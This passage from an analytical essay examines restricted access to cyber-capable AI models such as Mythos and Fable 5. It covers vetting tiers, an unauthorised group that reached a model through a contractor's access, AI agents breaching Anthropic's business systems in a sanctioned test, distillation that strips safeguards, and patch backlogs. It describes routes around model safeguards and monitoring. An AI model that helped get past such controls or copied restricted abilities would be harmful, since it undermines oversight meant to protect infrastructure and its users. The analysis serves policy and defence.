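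AISI separately tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack, which it finished in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish the attack only about 3% of the time. To finish it 30% of the time, a model would have to get each step right about 96% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase how often a model completes an attack.

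An attacker can also try again. At a 30% success rate, four attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. But the 30% comes from only ten attempts, so the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was also simulated, and in a real company a failed attempt might alert its defenders.

### Whom Anthropic admitted

The first users were eleven large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in it.

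In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't list these requirements, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

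Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that releasing such a model to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, it released such a model, Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It may have given up precision to release Fable 5, which at first refused almost all questions about biology.

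Within days of the launch, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had suspended both models to comply with a US government order citing national security. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval.

By October, security professionals could apply for access themselves. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

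- Defense, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins
- Red Team, which adds authorised attacks on a client's systems and is open only to organisations
- Specialized, which has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls.

Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier. At the other end of the scheme, individuals such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply for the Defense tier. This is fairer to people outside large companies, but individuals have less of a public record to check, and an attacker could pose as a researcher.

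### GPT-6 Astra and the public version

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework the company uses to judge dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic's restricted models now work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Ordinary customers can therefore use a strong model for tasks the safeguards don't block. But outsiders, who in April had no legitimate way to send Mythos Preview a request, can now send requests to a model with the same skills as the restricted one and try to find one that gets past the safeguards, until the developer notices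 and bans the account.

The scores that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 show that limiting access to powerful capabilities now depends little on withholding the model itself. On one test of hacking ability, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed. At least on this test, the public already had a more skilled model than a restricted one from the same month, but ordinary customers could not use it without its safeguards.

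### People who got in anyway

At least one group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, describes them as members of a private online chat group that looks for unreleased models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and information from another company's data leak. They also guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

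The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and did nothing harmful. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that the group avoided hacking tasks to lower the risk of detection. A careful criminal might also have done this at first. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment. It did not say in its statement whether it had noticed the group before the journalists did.

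The contractor's role matters because each new organisation adds people who might lend or lose their access. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, Anthropic would have to assume that some are impostors and rely on monitoring to find them.

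Somebody who stole the model's files could run it privately for as long as they liked, as with an open-weight model, without having to get past any of these controls. No public evidence suggests that this has happened to a Mythos model, but a security test in October 2026 breached some of Anthropic's other systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a company that does cyber work for the US government, looked for weaknesses under Anthropic's reward programme. Its human researchers failed for several days. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in another supplier's business software, and reached sales, personnel and IT systems, but not the source code or the model files. Anthropic says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. A foreign intelligence service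 would probably be quieter and more patient than Cathedral was.

### Whether the restrictions have worked

Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse gives the best evidence that they have. Only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and in that case a company tried to copy the model's abilities. The company appears to be the Chinese developer Zhipu, which wanted Fable's hacking skills for its own models. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable.

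GTG-50020, the group that attacked thirty AI companies, also failed to achieve its stated goal in attacking the industry, access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic says all of them failed. The keys it stole belonged to Anthropic's customers and did not give access to the unreleased model. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

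These results are encouraging, but they come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and they include only misuse that it detected. Criminals also had less than three months to misuse Fable 5 before the report's period ended in August, because Anthropic released it in June and soon suspended it for a time. And the members of a chat group had reached an unreleased model where GTG-50020, an experienced criminal group, failed, apparently because one of them had a contractor's access. We can therefore infer little from GTG-50020's failure about how a similar group would do with inside help.

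In both cases, the attackers also settled for something else. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. GTG-50020 continued its attacks with the keys it had. The spies, extortionists and activists in Anthropic's other cases did all their damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models Anthropic sold to everyone. Restricting access can prevent only the additional harm that a stronger model would have allowed, and nobody has measured how large that is.

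### A delay of several months

Private copies limit what one company's restrictions can achieve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models are, overall, about four months behind the best models. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have been due between early August and early November 2026.

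A typical gap is a weak basis for predicting when others will match a particular model, especially if it was an unusually large step forward. In June, Anthropic forecast a longer gap. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Although the forecasts differ by months, under both the restriction delays attackers but does not keep them out permanently.

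Copying probably helps keep the delay short. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic says it has detected unauthorised copying by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July. According to its research, a copy can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern dangerous subjects, and the original's safeguards don't carry over. Several of the accused companies publish open-weight models, so some of what they copy may become available to anyone.

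Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in accusing them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that American security agencies have made a similar accusation. If the accusations are right, restricted access has a further advantage, since people can't copy a model they can't query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

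### The case for openness and the case for restriction

People who favour open-weight models can point out that criminals already have what they need. The attacks described above succeeded with publicly sold models or stolen keys, so an open release might add little to the harm, and it would greatly help defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get access from Anthropic, but could download an open model today. Openness also spreads power. When the US government objected to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, every customer lost access at once, so an organisation in another country has good reason to want a model that nobody else can switch off.

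A company that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to trust a supplier with its private data. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, including confidential documents and working passwords. Outside researchers also learn more from open models. Gupta and colleagues could trace how refusal weakens inside a model because they could download the models and examine their internal activity.

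People who favour restriction reply that an open release is permanent. A developer that discovers its hosted model gives real help with a pathogen can change the filters the same day, but it can't recall model files that thousands of people have already copied. Monitoring also lets developers alert others to misuse, as well as ban users. Anthropic could see the requests from the missile builders in Yemen and the drone programmers in Russia, so governments got a warning and the public learned about both groups. If they had used private models, probably nobody would have noticed.

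Supporters of restricted access can also answer that today's criminals doing well with weaker models doesn't show that stronger ones would add nothing. The most serious worry is about abilities that attackers don't yet have. An open release gives those abilities to everyone at once, including the very few people who want mass death. A developer that restricts a model can give more defenders access over time, as Anthropic has done, but it can't take the files back from attackers once it has released them.

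The two sides disagree mainly about how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do, and about whether defenders can use the delay. Both depend on the kind of harm. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, a few months may be long enough for the maker to fix it and for most people to install the update. An attacker who gets the model after that can no longer use that flaw against most people. A dangerous pathogen can't be fixed with a software update, so several months would help only if governments used them to prepare, for instance by extending DNA screening to every customer.

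## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The months gained by restricting access help only if defenders use them. Some researchers think defenders would do well even without the delay. They accept that AI helps attackers, but point out that banks, software companies and governments have the same AI, can afford much more of it, and often get it first. If they are right, the fifth premise is false for many kinds of harm, and society will cope with AI misuse much as it coped with earlier waves of computer crime.

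In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect trained refusals to remain a weak defence, because a model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from one meant for fraud. They would put most of the effort outside the model, into the barriers an attack has to get past, such as email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and companies that sell biological materials. They also expect AI to help defenders, because a company can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before anyone attacks. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, has long held a similar but blunter view, that the answer to a criminal with an AI is better AI for everyone else.

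*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right. The question became practical in 2026, when companies and governments had to decide who could use Anthropic's Mythos models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that harsh restrictions also affect the start-ups and independent researchers who build new defences.

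### From a flaw to an installed fix

The objection is easiest to test in software, where most flaws go through the same stages. The first is finding the flaw, which AI helps both attackers and defenders do. A defender who finds it first reports it privately to the software's maintainers, usually with a deadline after which he will publish the flaw.

The maintainers then write a fix, called a patch, and release it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that this took two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A model can draft a patch in minutes, but somebody has to check that it fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else.

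Releasing the patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which tools like exploit_agent use to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that in August 2026, security researchers built working attacks on two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Criminals then used AI to help build and test their own attacks, and targeted hundreds of organisations.

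The last stage, installation, is slow. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined known flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the gateways that employees use to log in from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

A typical organisation takes about 32 days to install a patch, so an attacker who needs one day to turn the patch into an attack has about 31 days to use it. If the same work used to take him three weeks by hand, he had only 11 days, and AI has nearly tripled his time. Using AI to write the patch twice as fast doesn't shorten this period, because it begins after the patch comes out, so defenders can shorten it only by installing patches faster.

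AI has done less to speed up installation, because much of the delay doesn't come from writing code. Many companies run old versions of software because an upgrade might break something they depend on. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a service from IBM and Red Hat that rewrites each fix to suit the old version a customer still uses. Waiting can also be sensible, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in an update. Willison (2026) suggests that the best current defence is to wait a few days before installing new releases, in case somebody else spots a problem. But waiting that long can also be risky, because an attack on PaperCut took less than a few days to build.

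Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines in response to these pressures. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company reasons that models now help write fixes, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before it releases the full technical details, down from 45. At the pace Verizon reported, most organisations would not have finished installing the patch by then.

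### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave large software makers early access to Mythos Preview, is the biggest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. More than 33,000 flaws, including some that Anthropic found itself, were serious. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, because its figure comes from a survey of only some partners.

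Much less is known about how many of these flaws the partners fixed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports 33 respondents and over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws. But Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the real share could be much higher.

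The numbers are more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

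More than half of Anthropic's reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Even so, maintainers had patched only about 12% of what was reported, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The backlog is also growing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) recorded 421 patches in early September, so maintainers added 208 in about eight weeks, or 26 a week. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws still open in November would take more than three years to patch, even if Anthropic reported no more. In the same eight weeks, Anthropic's models flagged nearly 12,000 new possible flaws.

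Garrity, the project's most persistent outside auditor, works for VulnCheck, a company that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 more than in September. Anthropic also published the higher total of 629, and the gap makes progress hard to judge. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had earlier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

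In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some patches came out without an announcement, and the volunteers who maintain much of this software had too much to do. Those reports have now passed 90 days, so the first reason no longer applies, but the explanation that volunteers are overworked still seems right. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked detail or described no real error.

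Better reports would save these volunteers some work. Anthropic also runs a free scanner that sends its findings to maintainers without human review. The scanner's published reports include 34 on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of these were not security flaws and six were minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and maintainers 51.3%.

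Organisations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 in widely used programming libraries, though they haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were.

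Google and OpenAI published smaller results in October 2025. Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. OpenAI said that ten of the flaws found by its Aardvark agent had received official identifiers. A count of fixes can't be compared with a count of discoveries, and both results predate the much stronger models of 2026.

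Defenders have the same AI as attackers, and some had it early, but the benefits have gone mostly to organisations with staff and control over their own code. *The dual use gap*, an essay on OpenAI's defensive programme Daybreak, supports the programme but questions who is included in the "us" that it defends. AI companies have put some money into closing this gap. According to the Atlantic Council, they and others gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the flood of reports. Anthropic also said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

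### When both sides invest more

Giving both attackers and defenders more AI can shift the balance between them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when neither side searches software very hard for flaws, most stay hidden. As both search more, attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. With enough searching, defenders find nearly all the flaws, leaving little for attackers to use.

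A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works, and how it can fail. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find in time. An attacker can use a flaw if he has found it and the defenders haven't both found and fixed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

100 × q × (1 − f × q)

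| Chance that each side finds a flaw (q) | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% | If they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

In this model, better searching eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix all of them, the number of usable flaws rises to 25 as searching improves and then falls almost to zero, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument implies. If they fix only half, the number never falls. It starts to fall only once q passes 1/(2f), which is at least 100% when f is a half or less.

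Verizon's 54% would barely pass this test, and the 12% of reported open-source flaws that maintainers have patched would fail it. Neither figure matches the model's f exactly, because Verizon counted flaws that attackers were already using, which owners have most reason to fix, and more open-source patches will come. Still, the comparison suggests that fixing flaws and installing the patches now matter more to the outcome than getting better at finding flaws.

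In the same model, if a head start lets defenders find 90 of 100 flaws while attackers find 50, attackers can use five flaws when defenders fix all they find, but about 28 when defenders fix only half. An advantage in AI is therefore worth much less to an organisation that can't fix flaws as fast as it finds them.

Attackers and defenders often use similar models, so their discoveries tend to overlap. Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and 18 of the flaws Anthropic had revealed by September were patched before it reported them. This overlap helps defenders who fix flaws quickly, because an attacker's model will tend to find ones they have already fixed, but it hurts slow defenders, because someone else has probably found the same flaw while they were waiting.

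The model also assumes a fixed program, but companies constantly add new code, much of it now written by AI. If defenders search that code for flaws before releasing it, attackers may never see most of them. This is the best reason for long-term optimism, and Anthropic hopes the result will be "a permanent advantage for defenders". The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, also hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually bring a new balance. Until then, he argues, defenders' investment has to grow as fast as attackers' abilities.

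The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, calls this contest a "treadmill" and doubts that defenders can count on staying ahead through skill. Defenders can depend less on winning by limiting what an attacker can do after getting in, for example with separate networks, backups that an intruder can't alter, and manual controls for machinery. These measures work even against flaws that nobody has found yet. Organisations have long been advised to adopt them, but many have not.

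### Fraud and disease

A company can fix a flaw in a browser once and send the update to everyone, but it has no equivalent way to protect its customers from fraud. Fraud may become more common if software gets safer. According to a history of the subject in Lawfare, deception mattered less to attackers in the early days of computer security because vulnerable machines were everywhere. If flaws become scarce, more attackers will probably start with a fake job offer, as the Binance thieves did.

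Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works quite well for fraud, however, because most frauds have to pass through a bank or an email provider. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Banks can also sometimes recover stolen money, which can reduce the damage when a fraud succeeds.

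The difficulty for defenders is the volume of attacks. Suppose a bank's filter stops 99% of fraudulent payments and criminals attempt 100 a day, so one gets through. If AI lets them attempt 10,000 a day, 100 get through, and the filter would have to stop 99.99% to bring losses back to where they were. A stricter filter would also block more honest customers. If a bank that handles a million payments a day wrongly stops just one in 1,000, it blocks 1,000 legitimate payments every day.

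With disease, the later stages of defence are much slower and some of the harm is permanent. During the Covid pandemic, the first fully tested vaccines took a record time of about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. AI might shorten the design stage, but people still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and inject it. Software companies can learn from a successful attack and release a patch, but relying on that approach against a disease that spreads quickly would lead to many deaths.

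We can't assume that Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern will hold for pathogens. Their argument about software relies on defenders using up a limited supply of flaws. There is no short list of possible pathogens to work through, and finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't enable anyone to remove it. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of good masks, don't depend on which pathogen is spreading, but they cost money for years before anyone needs them.

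For biological weapons, downstream defence mainly means stopping attackers before they get the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor favour checks when people buy them, and the new American policy on DNA orders moves towards this, though it covers only researchers with federal funding. The practical difficulty of making these weapons also helps defenders, at least until models and automated laboratories make it easier.

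### How we could tell who is winning

The most obvious measure, the number of reported attacks, depends on both how many attacks take place and what share of them people detect. Suppose 1,000 attacks take place one year and defenders detect 20% of them. The next year there are 800 attacks, and better tools let defenders detect 40%. Reports rise from 200 to 320, although attacks have fallen by a fifth. According to Kumari's account of Google's report, the number of flaws disclosed and exploited nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Defenders were searching much harder than before, so disclosures would have risen even if attackers had made no progress.

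The companies that published these numbers also have a commercial reason to choose figures that suit them, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Google sells security services, and Anthropic sells access to the models that find the flaws. VulnCheck's business depends on the idea that most flaws don't matter and that customers need help finding the ones that do.

VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic discovered. For AI-discovered flaws in general, the figure in the first half of 2026 was 14 of 1,061, about the usual rate. The low figure for Anthropic's discoveries is reassuring but hard to interpret. It might mean that the flaws were never much use to attackers, or that finding them first prevented attacks, as intended. Some attacks will also have gone unnoticed.

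Blank wants governments and security companies to measure the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders can stop. They could start by comparing how long the typical organisation takes to install a patch with how long attackers take to build a working attack from it. Defenders would be ahead on this measure if the organisation finished first, but on the figures above it takes 32 days and attackers may need only one day. A rise in the share of discovered flaws that people have fixed would also be good evidence that defenders were doing better, as would a fall in the success rate of agents like the lone hacker's, which broke into roughly one site in twelve.

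Financial losses are harder to distort than incident counts, because victims and insurers notice missing money whether or not their detection tools improve. But losses take months to add up, and a single theft like the one from Binance can dominate a year's total. There is no useful data series for biological attacks, because a year without one looks the same whether the defences worked or nobody tried.
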